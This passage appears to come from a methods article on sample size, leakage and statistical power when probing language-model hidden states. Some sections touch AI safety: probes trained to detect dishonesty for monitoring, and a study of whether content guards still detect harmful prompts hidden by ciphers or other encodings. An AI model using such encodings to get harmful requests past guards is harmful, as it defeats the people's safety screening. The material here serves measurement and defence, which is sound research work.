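They also checked how much the weights depend on the particular training items. They retrained the probe 20 times, each time dropping a random 20% of the items, and compared the resulting directions. The typical cosine similarity was 0.90 for the tuned penalty and 0.81 for the fixed one, and the difference of means was more stable on average than either. These similarities are higher than fresh datasets would give, since any two runs shared most of their items. But the check needs no new data, and if dropping a fifth of the items changes a probe's direction a lot, the probe probably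 has too few items.

### Items per dimension

In the simple model above, n and p affect accuracy only through their ratio. *RAPTOR* derives the same result for ridge logistic regression, assuming Gaussian states, labels that depend on one true direction, and numbers of items and dimensions that grow together with a fixed ratio δ = n/p. The learned weights have a component of length α along the true direction and a noise component of length σ at right angles to it. For a given signal strength, accuracy depends only on α/σ. The probe guesses when this ratio is zero and is as good as the labels allow when it is very large. The penalty strength λ affects both components, and accuracy can rise and then fall as λ increases.

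On this theory, 100 items for a 4,096-dimensional state are as good as 25 items for a 1,024-dimensional one, if the signal is equally strong. This is one reason a reader learns little from the number of items without knowing the size of the hidden state.

To test the theory, Gao and colleagues trained probes on six fractions of the data in 12 combinations of model, dataset and layer. The predicted and measured accuracies had a median correlation of 0.90. This is weaker support for the theory than it looks, because within each combination they varied only the number of items, not the number of dimensions. The result therefore can't show that the ratio of items to dimensions matters rather than the number of items alone. Accuracy usually rises with more data, and any two rising curves correlate strongly. They also report the correlation for the best penalty in the range they tried. The experiment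 confirms that more items give better probes on real states, but it doesn't show how many items per dimension are enough.

### Learning curves

A researcher can check for a shortage of training items by plotting a learning curve, training the probe on, say, 25, 50, 100 and 200 items and scoring every version on the same held-out items. Each size needs its own choice of λ and several random subsets, since small subsets differ a lot.

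If accuracy is still rising at the largest training set size, the final score is a lower bound on what that kind of probe could reach. A null result in that case means the researcher ran out of items before the probe stopped improving. If accuracy has levelled off well above chance, more training items of the same kind will add little.

A curve that is flat near 50% is harder to interpret, because the property may be absent or accuracy may be rising too slowly to see. In the hardest case in the table, doubling the training set from 50 items to 100 raises the true accuracy only from 57% to 60%. With 100 test items, the standard error of a score is about 5 points, so the curve could easily look flat even though the best possible accuracy is 90%.

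Neuroscientists have produced a two-point learning curve by discarding data. In *The Neural Representation of a Repeated Standard Stimulus in Dyslexia* (2022), Beach, Ozernov-Palchik and colleagues played trains of four to six identical syllables to 24 adults with dyslexia and 24 without, and recorded their brain activity with magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the brain's magnetic fields. For each person, they trained linear classifiers to distinguish the first syllable of a train from a later repetition. They expected the fifth and sixth repetitions to be the easiest to tell from the first, but accuracy was lower for these than for the second to fourth.

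The number of recordings differed too. Each person had nearly 600 usable recordings of the second, third and fourth syllables, about 390 of the fifth and about 195 of the sixth. Beach and colleagues therefore cut every set down to the size of the smallest and ran the analysis again. With only the number of recordings changed, accuracy fell significantly in all eight comparisons, four in each group. In the group without dyslexia, the difference between first and second syllables had been decodable with the full data, but after the cut accuracy was no longer significantly above chance.

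The cut also left fewer recordings for testing, which makes scores noisier. That noise raises some people's scores and lowers others', so it wouldn't lower a group average by itself. The fall in the averages therefore suggests that the classifiers had become worse. Beach and colleagues concluded that researchers shouldn't compare decoding scores from analyses with very different numbers of trials.

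Eger, Daxenberger and Gurevych (2020) examined an older disagreement about how much training data probes should have in *How to Probe Sentence Embeddings in Low-Resource Languages*. Some researchers held that probes need plentiful data to extract what a representation contains. Others, including Hewitt and Liang, pointed out that a powerful probe with enough data can learn almost any task by itself. Eger and colleagues probed seven sentence encoders, models that turn a sentence into one list of numbers, for nine properties of English. They used four kinds of classifier and training sets of 2,000 to 100,000 sentences to test whether the encoders' scores kept the same pattern when the training set size changed.

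Eger and colleagues often found that encoders ranked differently when the training size changed. For logistic regression, the correlation between the scores at two sizes averaged about 0.8 but fell to about 0.5 for the least similar pair. The scores from 10,000 and 20,000 sentences agreed best with the others, and those from 2,000 and 100,000 agreed least. Part of this pattern must come from the design, because the smallest and largest sizes have neighbours on only one side. The study also measured agreement between sizes, not how much accuracy a small set loses, and Eger and colleagues warn against mistaking their "region of stability" for a region of truth. Still, it shows that even with thousands of items, the training size can affect which of two encoders appears to carry more information.

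### Description-length probing

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, summarized the learning curve as a single number: how many bits it takes to send the labels to someone who already has the hidden states. If a probe learns the property from few examples, it can predict most of the labels, so the message is short.

One of their methods transmits the labels in blocks. With 20 items and two equally common labels, the sender transmits the first ten labels at one bit each, and both sides train the same probe on them. The probe then assigns probabilities to the next ten labels, and sending a label with probability q takes −log₂ q bits. If the probe gives each correct label a probability of 0.8, these ten labels take 3.2 bits, so the total is 13.2 bits instead of 20. With more items, the two sides retrain the probe after each block. The total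 then reflects the whole learning curve, including the early part, when the probe has trained on few items.

A representation from which a probe learns quickly therefore scores better than one from which it learns slowly, even if both eventually reach the same accuracy. In a small study, though, almost the whole message comes from the early part of the learning curve. An overconfident probe can produce a longer message than using no probe. If it gives its preferred label a probability of 0.9 and is right only half the time, the second ten labels take 17.4 bits, for a total of 27.4, compared with 20 without a probe. With only 20 items, a long message is no better evidence that the representation lacks the information than low accuracy is.

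### When one class is scarce

A large training set can still have too few items in one class. This is common in safety research, where examples of normal behaviour are plentiful but examples of the misbehaviour a monitor must recognise are rare. In the workshop paper *Training Reliable Activation Probes With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025) trained probes to detect spam and dishonesty using between 1 and 10 positive examples. They compared balanced training sets with sets that also had thousands of negative examples. On average, the probes trained with many negatives performed better for the same number of positives.

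For a difference-of-means probe, the error in the weights is proportional to 1/n₊ + 1/n₋, where n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of positive and negative items. With five of each, this is 0.4. With five positives and 5,000 negatives, it is about 0.2, the same as with ten of each. Adding negatives to a balanced set can therefore reduce the error by at most as much as doubling both classes would, and after that only more positives help. A logistic probe may gain more from extra negatives, because it can also use them to learn which directions contain only noise.

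Tyagi and Heimersheim also had a language model write extra positive examples. This helped about as much as doubling the number of real ones, but too many generated examples made the probes worse. Larger models needed fewer positives. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026), a paper that tests the same methods, gives three reasons for caution: spam is a simple concept for a modern language model, some of the generated examples were very similar to one another, and the experiments used a single layer in each model. A subtle property might need many more than ten positives, so these results don't make a null result from a handful of examples reliable.

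A study of this kind also can't rely on plain accuracy. With five positives and 5,000 negatives, a classifier that always predicts "negative" is right 99.9% of the time.

### Scores below chance

Small training sets can produce scores clearly worse than guessing. In the earlier leave-one-out example with ten blue and ten green items, a probe that learned only the more common training label got all 20 wrong.

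A difference-of-means probe can also score below chance, even though it uses the states. Suppose the states are pure noise and the researcher leaves out one of the ten blue items. The blue average now comes from nine states and the green average from ten. An average of fewer noisy states lies further from the centre, so the held-out state tends to be closer to the green average, and the probe labels it green. If the noise is equal in all 4,096 directions, the expected accuracy is about 23% with 20 items and 47% with 100. Leaving out one blue and one green item at a time removes this bias.

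Balanced topics cause a similar problem. Suppose a set of true and false statements about cities includes ten about India, five true and five false, and a random split puts eight in the training set. If five of the eight are true, both test statements must be false. A probe that detects the topic but not the truth learns to answer "true" for India and gets both wrong. If it guesses whenever the training statements are evenly split, its average accuracy on the test statements across random splits is 28%.

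This can happen in datasets that don't seem small. Truth probes have scored below 50% on 1,500 statements about cities and 1,500 negated ones, and may have done so because the training and test statements were dependent. The training set had 2,400 statements and the hidden states had 5,120 dimensions, so a linear probe could fit chance patterns in every topic.

Beach and colleagues also saw scores below chance. In a final analysis, they split their data by syllable, which left at most 14 recordings of each change from one syllable to another. They could not reliably decode any of these changes, and classifiers that compared two presentations of the same syllable scored below 50%. They attributed this to few samples combined with a tiny effect, and declined to draw any conclusion about how the brain responds to particular syllables.

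A score of 35% is therefore no stronger evidence that the property is absent than a score of 50%, and it doesn't show that the probe has found the property and reversed it. The researcher should compare the score with scores from shuffled labels under the same cross-validation, because those can fall below 50% for the same reason. If the shuffled scores average 40%, a score of 50% on the real labels may be a sign that the probe can weakly decode the property.

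### Probes that fail to train

Sometimes a probe doesn't even learn its training items. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) had this problem in their preprint *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, which studies models that reason in writing before they answer. They wanted to know whether a probe placed in the middle of the reasoning reads the model's final answer or only the candidate answer it is about to mention.

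On a synthetic task, a small probe at the token just before a wrong candidate's name predicted that name with 96.6% accuracy in Qwen3.5-4B, against 23.4% by chance. Han and colleagues then switched on the model's thinking mode and tried a probe that uses attention to combine the states at all earlier positions. In a preliminary check, training loss fell for only 2 of 12 probes for the next candidate. In the larger Qwen3-8B, one of the three training runs at each of the two layers they examined ended with a higher loss than it started with. The final losses were about what uniform guessing would give.

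Han and colleagues had decided beforehand not to compute statistics for any probe that failed its training check, so they didn't calculate accuracies for these cases. Their rule is that "a probe that does not train is not a null". If they had scored the probes anyway, the results would probably have been near chance, and a reader could have concluded that the states didn't carry the next candidate. But the simpler probe had decoded it almost perfectly on the same task, although at different positions and with thinking switched off.

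In another experiment, Han and colleagues saw the opposite failure, overfitting. They trained four probes of increasing size to predict the final answer from states before the reasoning began. Training accuracy rose from 30% to 96% as the probes got larger, while accuracy on new items stayed between 16% and 19%, near chance (17.6%). These probes had learned their training items, so their low scores on new items at least count as a test of those probes on those states. When a probe with more dimensions than items and little regularisation can't fit its training labels, the likely cause is a fault in the procedure, such as a bad learning rate or a bug in the labels.

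One failed run can also distort an average. In an exploratory comparison on multiple-choice questions, Han and colleagues measured the probes' advantage over baseline for the next candidate and for the final answer, then subtracted the second from the first. At one layer of Qwen3.5-4B, two of the three runs gave differences of −0.318 and −0.352. The third gave +0.345, and in that run the probe for the final answer had not improved on its validation items. The average was −0.108, about a third of the difference in either of the other two runs.

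## What counts as one item?

Han and colleagues trained some of their probes three times on the same items. The repeated runs show how much a result depends on the random start of training, but not how the probe would perform on other items. A power calculation needs the number of items, and counting each run as a separate item overstates the test's power.

Most probing studies have more rows of data than items. A researcher may record the hidden states at a dozen tokens of one sentence, put one noun into eight templates (sentence frames with a gap), write five paraphrases, or repeat a cross-validation with 100 random splits. A probe tends to get rows from the same item right or wrong together. If it predicts "green" from "The color of a tomato is", it will probably also predict "green" from "What color is a tomato?" Tokens in the same sentence share much of their context. Splitting 20 items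 in 1,000 different ways still leaves 20 items, and running a language model twice on the same text gives the same hidden states, apart from rounding.

Which rows count as separate items depends on what the researcher wants to claim. Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2018), in *Interpreting encoding and decoding models*, discuss a decoder that tells a single picture of a cat from a single picture of a dog. If it works on new recordings of the same two pictures, the recordings carry information about which picture the person saw, but that would be true even of recordings from the retina. To show that a brain region separates cats from dogs, the researcher has to test the decoder on pictures of different cats and dogs. Adding pictures doesn't help if the training and test sets share them, because a linear decoder has enough weights to overfit a larger set too.

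When a language model study tests every noun in the same eight templates, it can show that a result doesn't depend on one wording. But the sample size for a claim about nouns in general is still the number of nouns. For a claim about new templates, the sample size is eight, however many nouns the study uses.

### The effective number of items

Suppose a test set has n rows, m from each item, and the probe gets each row right with probability q. The variance of one row is then v = q(1 − q). Let r be the correlation between two rows of the same item. It is 0 if the probe's success on one is unrelated to its success on the other, and 1 if the probe always gets both right or both wrong. The number of right answers for one item has a variance of

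m·v + m(m − 1)·r·v = m·v · [1 + (m − 1) r]

The first term is the variance for m independent rows. The second adds a covariance of r·v for each of the m(m − 1) ordered pairs of rows. Statisticians call the factor in square brackets the design effect. Dividing the number of rows by it gives the effective number of items:

effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1) r)

The table applies this to 10 inputs, each written in 8 templates, for a total of 80 rows with two equally common labels. The false positive column gives the rate for a one-sided binomial test at the 5% level that treats all 80 rows as independent. The last column gives the minimum detectable effect of a binomial test on the effective number of items.

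| Correlation r | Design effect | Effective number of items | False positives if rows count as items | True accuracy detected with 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 80 | 5% | 0.64 |
| 0.5 | 4.5 | 18 | about 20% | 0.78 |
| 1 | 8 | 10 | 38% | 0.92 |

With 80 independent rows, the cut-off is 48 right answers, or 60%. If the templates always agree, a guessing probe reaches 60% by getting at least six of the ten inputs right, which happens 38% of the time. A researcher who gets a null result may also believe that the test would have detected a true accuracy of 0.64, when it could reliably detect only 0.78 or 0.92.

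Adding templates barely increases the effective number of items. At r = 0.5, going from 8 templates to 80 raises it from 18 to just under 20, which is the limit however many templates are used. Doubling the inputs to 20 while keeping 8 templates doubles it to 36.

Researchers can avoid the problem without knowing r by giving each item one score, such as the share of its rows that the probe gets right, and analysing those scores.

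### Two inputs out of ten

*Steerable but Not Decodable*, a single-author preprint, trains probes to predict short answers, such as a country's capital or a word's first letter, and presents every input in eight templates. The paper splits the data by input, so all eight versions of a country stay together in either the training set or the test set. But for some tasks, a note on sample sizes counts 10 test inputs in 8 templates as "~80 examples" and describes selectivity of at least 0.20 as robust at that size.

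If the templates always agree, a selectivity of 0.20 on 10 inputs means that the real probe gets two more inputs right than the control probe. If there are also no inputs that the control gets right and the real probe gets wrong, McNemar's test gives p = 0.50. A less extreme assumption is that the two probes disagree on 40% of the rows. In this case r describes the row-by-row difference between the probes, and the 95% confidence interval around 0.20 is ±0.13 at r = 0, ±0.28 at r = 0.5 and ±0.37 at r = 1. The interval excludes zero only if r is below about 0.19, which is unlikely when the templates ask the same question in different words.

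The count of 10 seems too low, though, because the paper lists 90 countries, and a fifth of 90 is 18. With 18 test inputs, the confidence interval for a selectivity of 0.20 excludes zero if r is below about 0.45. On capitals, the probe on the base version of Llama had a selectivity of 0.27, which is 39 of 144 rows, or about five inputs. If the templates always agreed, the p-value could be no lower than 0.0625. For first letters on the instruction-tuned version of Gemma, the same probe design had a selectivity of 0.57, or almost ten of 17 inputs, which would be significant even if the templates always agreed. The paper reports each probe at the layer where the real labels scored highest, out of 16 or 21 layers, which also favours the real labels.

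Counting inputs also changes the meaning of the paper's six object-colour nulls, in which the control probes outscored the real ones:

| Model | Real labels | Control labels | Selectivity | Highest selectivity possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, base | 0.824 | 0.882 | −0.059 | 0.118 |
| Llama, instruction-tuned | 0.882 | 0.956 | −0.074 | 0.044 |
| Gemma, base | 0.882 | 0.963 | −0.081 | 0.037 |
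| Gemma, instruction-tuned | 0.882 | 0.934 | −0.052 | 0.066 |
| Mistral, base | 0.868 | 0.941 | −0.074 | 0.059 |
| Mistral, instruction-tuned | 0.882 | 0.985 | −0.103 | 0.015 |

These scores are so high because an answer counts as right if it is among the probe's ten best guesses, and there are only about eight colours. A probe can ignore the object, list the common colours and score close to 100%. The last column is one minus the control score, which is the highest selectivity a probe could reach. The paper requires a selectivity of at least 0.05, so even a perfect probe would have failed on three of the six models.

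The control's lead doesn't mean much either. The largest gap, on instruction-tuned Mistral, is 14 of 136 rows, or fewer than two of the 17 test objects. Four of the six real probes had the same score, 0.882, which is what a probe would score by getting 15 of the 17 objects right in every template. This suggests r was close to 1 on this task and the eight templates added almost no information. The paper concludes that its decoders could recover no information about the colour of particular objects. A test that scored only the probe's first guess would have been more likely to detect such information.

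### A t-test over repeated fits

In *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, Li and Kim (2026) asked whether 25 models, with 14 million to 14 billion parameters, represent the difference between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. Much of their material came from BLiMP, a collection of 67 English datasets. Each dataset has 2,000 sentences in matched pairs, such as "These dogs like to jump" and "These dogs likes to jump".

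For each comparison, Li and Kim trained a difference-of-means probe 100 times, usually on a new random set of 1,600 sentences, and scored it on sentences outside that set. They also trained probes on shuffled labels. They counted a probe as successful if its accuracy averaged at least 5 points higher with real labels than with shuffled ones and the difference was significant under Welch's t-test, which compares two averages without assuming equal spread.

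The t-test treats the refits as its sample, but researchers can add refits without adding any sentences. Suppose accuracy has a standard deviation of 2 points across refits and the real labels score 1 point higher on average. With 100 refits of each kind, t is 3.5 and the difference is highly significant. With 10,000 refits of each kind, a difference of 0.1 points gives the same t.

A significant result of this kind means that other random training sets from the same dataset would probably give a similar average. It doesn't account for variation between datasets or from the choice of sentences in each one. If the 2,000 sentences were independent, a new set would typically shift the accuracy by about 1 point either way. If they resembled one another, the shift would be larger.

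Whether a probe counts as successful therefore depends mostly on the 5-point margin. Li and Kim based this margin on probes for the word just before the error, where the two sentences of a pair don't yet differ in grammaticality. There, scores with the real labels ranged from 2.6 points below to 1.7 points above those with shuffled labels. The margin guards against false positives, but an "unsuccessful" probe may still be detecting something. An advantage of 4 points on 2,000 independent sentences would count as a failure even though it would be more than three standard errors from zero.

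The better evidence in this study comes from testing across datasets, which shows how probes do on new constructions, as repeated fits on one dataset can't. In one experiment, Li and Kim trained probes on example sentences from linguistics papers and a textbook, then tested them on all 67 BLiMP datasets. The probes succeeded on 9 datasets for the smallest model, at least 27 for every other model, and 63 for the best one.

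Li and Kim describe drawing the training sentences at random rather than in pairs. So when they trained and tested on the same dataset, about 80% of the test sentences would have had a partner in the training set with nearly the same words and the opposite label. This would tend to lower the scores, so it doesn't explain the successes.

### Leakage between training and test rows

In most designs, all the rows of an item have the same label. Splitting those rows between the training and test sets raises the scores, because the probe can identify the item and output the label it learned. Suppose a researcher labels each of 10 inputs by coin toss, writes each input in 8 templates, and sends 16 of the 80 rows to the test set at random. On average, each test row then has 5.7 other versions of its input in the training set. If the hidden states identify the input, the probe can score close to 100%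 on meaningless labels.

*Steerable but Not Decodable* shows how easily probes memorise. For 591 of its probes, the right answer was among the top ten predictions on at least 95% of training rows. On new inputs, 426 of these probes had the right answer in their top ten for fewer than 10% of rows. If the paper had split the data by row, many of them would probably have looked successful.

Researchers have made this mistake in published work on brain decoding. *The Repeated-Stimulus Confound in Electroencephalography* (Kilgallen, Pearlmutter and Siskind, 2025) examines a dataset of electroencephalography (EEG) recordings from ten people. Each person saw 72 pictures 72 times each, which gave 5,184 recordings per person. The pictures belonged to six categories, such as human faces and animal bodies. Of 19 papers that used the dataset, 18 appear to report decoders that were trained and tested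 on responses to the same pictures.

Kilgallen and colleagues trained 14 kinds of classifier and tested each on new responses to the training pictures and on responses to new pictures. Accuracy was 1.4 to 7.9 percentage points higher with the training pictures. They then made 12 artificial categories, each containing one picture from every real category, so the pictures in a category had nothing in common to decode. Chance accuracy was 8.3%. With the training pictures, 13 of the 14 classifiers scored significantly above chance, and the best reached 19.5%. With new pictures, all 14 scored between 8.2% and 8.8%, none significantly above chance.

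They note that a researcher could use the flawed method to "show" that people sense strangers' astrological signs from their faces. Their significance tests used one score per person, which is the right unit for a claim about people, but the leak affected every person's classifier, so averaging did not remove it.

Leakage can also occur when the test rows look quite different from the training rows. In the preprint *Unread or Unenforced?*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) studied two content guards, which are models that screen prompts for harmful requests. They asked whether the guards' internal states still carry a prompt's harmful meaning after it is encoded, for instance with a cipher. They trained a probe on 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts in plain text and then applied it to the same prompts in 19 encodings, so the training set contained the plain version of every test prompt.

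The table shows how many of the 19 encodings passed as more screens were applied to the probe's scores:

| Screen | Llama Guard 3 | WildGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Free permutation test | 17 | 12 |
| Permutation among prompts of similar length | 6 | 7 |
| Also clearly above the score on undecodable text | 4 | 4 |
| Also with test prompts held out of training | 3 | 4 |

The free permutation test shuffles the labels among all prompts. Harmful prompts were longer on average, so a probe could pass by detecting length. Shuffling only among prompts of similar length removes that advantage. For the third screen, Zhang and colleagues measured the probe's usual score on encodings that the guard's base model could not decode at all, and required a score clearly above it. By this standard, only 7 encodings were decodable for one guard and 5 for the other. If the guards shared their base models' limits,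 at least 10 of the first guard's 17 passes and 7 of the second's 12 were false positives.

Holding out the prompts themselves removed only one more encoding, so length affected the number of passes more than item leakage did. But leakage had a large effect on performance, which Zhang and colleagues measured as the probability that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one. The highest value fell from 0.985 to 0.845 when they trained on half the prompts and tested on the encoded versions of the other half.

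Some of that fall could come from the smaller training set. To isolate the leak, they also scored the same half-trained probes on encoded versions of their own training prompts. For seven combinations of guard and encoding that left the text largely recognisable, these scores were 0.15 to 0.24 higher than the scores on new prompts. For text that the base models couldn't decode, the difference was at most 0.05. A probe can recognise a prompt only if part of it survives the encoding, so the leak was largest where a real signal was also most likely.

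### Splitting, permuting and resampling by item

The remedy is to treat the item as the unit at every step of the analysis. The researcher keeps all rows of an item on the same side of every split, including the inner splits used to choose a layer or a penalty. Kilgallen and colleagues recommend holding out one stimulus per class at a time where feasible, which keeps the classes balanced and leaves as many stimuli as possible for training.

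In a permutation test, the researcher shuffles the labels among items, and every row takes its item's new label. Shuffling rows separately can hide leakage. In the coin-toss example, the probe scores close to 100% on the original labels and about 50% on labels shuffled by row, so the result looks highly significant. The probe also scores close to 100% on labels shuffled by item, so the original score is not significant.

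When labels are shuffled by item, the number of items also limits how small the p-value can be. Ten items, five with each label, allow 252 arrangements, so the smallest possible one-sided p-value is about 0.004. Six items, three with each label, allow only 20, so the smallest is 0.05. If every item contains both labels, as a pair of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences does, the researcher instead swaps the labels within randomly chosen items.

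The researcher can compute a confidence interval with an item-level bootstrap. With ten inputs, the researcher draws ten at random with replacement, keeps all eight rows of each, and recalculates the score. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the scores form the interval. Because each input's rows stay together, the interval reflects their correlation without an estimate of r.

Suppose the real probe and the control probe are tested on ten inputs, each in eight templates, for a total of 80 rows. The real probe's leads over the control probe on the ten inputs, counted in templates, are 8, 6, 5, 3, 1, 0, 0, −1, −2 and −4. These add up to 16, so the selectivity is 16/80, or 0.20. Suppose also that within each input, every disagreement between the probes favours the same probe.

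| Unit of analysis | p-value | 95% interval for selectivity |
|---|---|---|
| 80 rows | 0.005 | 0.07 to 0.33 |
| 10 inputs | 0.25 | about −0.1 to 0.5 |

The p-value for rows comes from McNemar's test, with 23 disagreements in favour of the real probe and 7 against. The p-value for inputs comes from randomly flipping the signs of the ten leads, as in Kwon's comparison of eight files. With so few inputs, even the item-level bootstrap interval tends to be slightly too narrow. A t-interval on the ten leads runs from −0.14 to 0.54.

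The researcher should resample the test items after scoring them, because resampling before the split can put copies of one item in both the training and test sets, which reintroduces the leak. Resampling the scored items holds the trained probe fixed, so the interval doesn't include the variation that would come from training on different items.

Items can come in families, such as ten statements about one country, and it is then safer to count each family as one unit. Grouping also affects claims that an effect is absent. An equivalence test, which checks whether an effect is too small to matter, can pass when the researcher treats each row as separate but fail when the rows are grouped by prompt.

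## How many items are enough, and what else raises power?

A study has enough items if it would probably detect the smallest effect that matters for its claim. If a probe is useful as a monitor only at 80% accuracy or higher, testing the trained probe on 20 items gives enough power. If the claim is that a colour is more decodable in paintings than in dreams, a difference between 75% and 70% accuracy may matter, and detecting it takes about 1,250 items in each condition.

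The researcher has to choose this effect based on the study's purpose, not its result. If the researcher instead takes the painting probe's 14 right answers out of 20 and calculates the power for a true accuracy of 70%, the answer is 42%, but this gives no information beyond the p-value. Treating a score below the cut-off as the true accuracy always gives a power below about 50%, so every null result looks underpowered, even one from a very large study. Power calculated from observed effects also tends to be too high, according to *Statistical Reliability of 10 Years of Cyber Security User Studies (Extended Version)* (2020), because small studies often overestimate effects.

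### Simulating the whole study

Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, set out a general way to estimate power by simulation in natural language processing. The researcher generates artificial results that contain an effect of a chosen size, applies the planned test, and counts how often the test rejects the null hypothesis. Card and colleagues took the simulation's other assumptions from the literature, validation data and outside datasets. *NLPStatTest* (2020), a paper on a toolkit for comparing language systems, describes power analysis as rare in the field but standard in psychology and clinical trials.

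A probing study has more steps than a comparison of two finished systems, so the simulation has to include them:

1. The researcher runs the model on many sentences of the planned kind and records the hidden states. These sentences need no labels, so they are cheap to collect.
2. A coin toss gives each sentence a label. The researcher adds a small fixed vector to the states of "blue" sentences and subtracts it from those of "green" ones, at the layers where the property might appear. All rows of an item get the same label. The length of the vector sets the strength of the effect.
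3. The researcher draws a sample of the planned size and runs the complete analysis, with the split by item, the choice of penalty, the search over layers and the item-level permutation test.
4. The researcher repeats this about 1,000 times. The share of significant results is the power at that sample size, with a standard error of about 1 point.
5. The researcher tries other sample sizes, and also runs the analysis without the added vector to check that false positives stay near 5%.

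The permutation test greatly increases the computation needed to estimate power by simulation. With 32 layers, five folds and 1,000 shuffles, each simulated dataset requires 160,000 probes. For planning, the researcher can instead simulate 1,000 datasets with no effect, find the best-layer score that only 5% of them exceed, and use it as the cut-off for 1,000 datasets simulated with an effect. Each sample size then requires 320,000 probes.

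A formula can replace the simulation in the simple model of a difference-of-means probe described earlier. The table uses the model's hardest case, with noise in all 4,096 directions and a best possible accuracy of 90%. The researcher trains the probe on half the items and tests it on the other half. The last column gives the power at one layer that carries the property, after a Bonferroni correction for 32 layers.

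| Items in total | True accuracy of the trained probe | Power with one layer fixed in advance | Power with 32 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 57% | 20% | 2% |
| 200 | 60% | 62% | 13% |
| 300 | 62% | 90% | 47% |
| 400 | 64% | 98% | 80% |

The study needs about 260 test items for one layer and 400 for a search over 32 layers, because a probe trained on so little data is much less accurate than the best possible probe, which reaches 90%. A researcher who planned the study from that 90% would conclude that 20 items were plenty.

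Power also depends on how the items are split between training and testing. *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (2016) notes that training on more items makes the classifier more accurate but leaves fewer items to test it on. With 200 items in the model above, power is 51% if the researcher trains on 50, 62% with 100 and 44% with 150. Training on anywhere from 80 to 120 items gives about 60%.

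### A formula for the size of a probing dataset

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *On the data requirements of probing*, proposed a shortcut for comparing two probing set-ups, such as the same probe on two language models. The researcher first runs both set-ups on a small pilot dataset and notes the difference in accuracy. A formula from learning theory then gives the number of training items each probe needs, so that its accuracy should be within half that difference of the best it could reach. If both are that close, the better set-up should still score higher. The validation and test sets require additional items, and in the paper's experiments each was a quarter of the size of the training set.

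The formula limits the gap between the accuracy of the trained probe and that of the best probe of the same kind:

gap ≤ √( 2 · ln(2|F|/δ) / n )

Here n is the number of training items, |F| is the number of different probes that training could produce, and δ is the probability that the limit fails, which Zhu and colleagues set at 10⁻⁸. The limit gets looser as |F| grows, because with more possible probes, one is more likely to fit the training items by luck.

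In their preprint, Zhu and colleagues miscalculate |F|, the number of possible probes. A linear probe on D-dimensional states has D + 1 numbers to learn, each typically stored as 32 bits, which allows 2³² values. They multiply 2³² by D + 1, but every value of one number can occur with every value of the others, so the correct count is 2^(32(D + 1)). For example, two weights with four possible values each give 4 × 4 = 16 probes, not 4 × 2 = 8.

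For 4,096-dimensional states and 65,536 training items, the preprint gives a maximum gap of 0.039. Correcting the error in the count raises the logarithm of |F| from about 30 to about 91,000 and the maximum gap to 1.67. Two accuracies cannot differ by more than 1, so the corrected limit rules nothing out. The preprint also gives 40,000 items as enough to keep the gap within 0.05, but the correct figure is about 73 million.

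Zhu and colleagues found that all measured accuracies except one outlier fell within the predicted margins. This shows that the accuracies varied little, but it doesn't show that the formula is valid. The abstract of the version they published in the *Findings of ACL 2022* still describes the recommended sizes as having sufficient power.

Zhu and colleagues measured power without relying on the formula. They trained probes on subsets of several large datasets, drew repeated samples from the test results, and counted how often McNemar's test was significant. They used BERT (an early Transformer) and GloVe (an older method that gives each word the same vector in every context).

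| Comparison | Property | Difference in accuracy | Smallest test set tried that gave enough power |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT and a copy trained further on scrambled text | Two words swapped | 9 to 15 points | 256 |
| BERT and GloVe | Past or present tense | 1 to 5 points | 4,096 |
| Linear and nonlinear probe on BERT | Sentence length | 2 to 5 points | 3,072 |
| Linear and nonlinear probe on BERT | Two words swapped | 1 to 2 points | more than 16,384 |

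For BERT and GloVe, 1,024 test items were too few. This agrees with the usual calculation for McNemar's test, which gives about 1,700 test items if the true difference is 3 points and the probes disagree on 20% of items. The training sets were always four times as large as the test sets, so the experiments can't separate the effect of a more precise test from that of a better-trained probe.

In the last row, Zhu and colleagues concluded that there was no difference. But if the probes disagreed on 20% of the items, even 16,384 test items would give 80% power only for a difference of about 1 point or more, so a smaller one could easily have gone undetected.

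For the comparison between BERT and GloVe, the formula recommended between 158,000 and 4.6 million training items, depending on the pilot. These numbers were sufficient but far larger than necessary, since about 16,000 training items, with 4,096 for testing, already gave enough power. Checking only whether a recommendation is sufficient would miss this excess. With the correct count, the recommendations would be about 360 times higher, or roughly 60 million to 1.7 billion items.

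The formula did well enough in these tests because it scales correctly with the difference in accuracy. The number of items a test needs grows with the inverse square of that difference, and for BERT the formula gives about 384 divided by the square of the difference. The miscount affects only the 384. The inverse square also explains why the recommendations varied so much. The pilots' estimates of the difference between BERT and GloVe ranged from 0.9 to 4.9 points, and squaring turns that fivefold range into a 29-fold one. The 0.9 came from one of the larger pilots, and Zhu and colleagues attribute it to poorly trained probes.

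### Why pilot studies mislead

Researchers usually follow up the pilots that look promising, and those tend to overestimate the effect. Suppose a probe's true accuracy is 70% and the researcher continues only if a 20-item pilot is significant. Pilots that pass will have an average accuracy of 80%. At that accuracy, a second 20-item test would have 80% power, but at the true accuracy of 70% it has 42%.

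*Detection ≠ Reliable Control* (Jisun, 2026), a single-author preprint on empathy in language models, gives an example of effects that shrank when more prompts were tested. Jisun found directions in the hidden states that correspond to empathy, changed the states along them, and had other models rate the empathy of the replies from 1 to 7. For one direction in Llama, the effect was 1.38 points in a pilot with 8 prompts but 0.62 with 50, and it was no longer significant (p = 0.107). A researcher who planned a study around 1.38 would have used about a fifth of the items needed to detect 0.62. Removing a direction from Gemma lowered the rating by 0.53 points with 15 prompts and by 0.40 with 50, and the smaller effect was still clearly significant.

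An effect disappeared with a larger sample in *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* (Asjad, 2026), another single-author preprint. A decompiler turns a compiled program back into readable code, but it gives the variables generic names. Asjad had a language model choose better names and measured their similarity to the originals. To find out what information the model used, Asjad removed parts of the input, such as the prefixes that show each variable's type. With 12 textbook functions, removing the prefixes appeared to reduce the improvement in the names by 0.054 (p = 0.021). With all 25 functions, the estimate was −0.005 (p = 0.65). Asjad had not registered this as a primary comparison, and the first result would not have survived a correction for the study's six comparisons.

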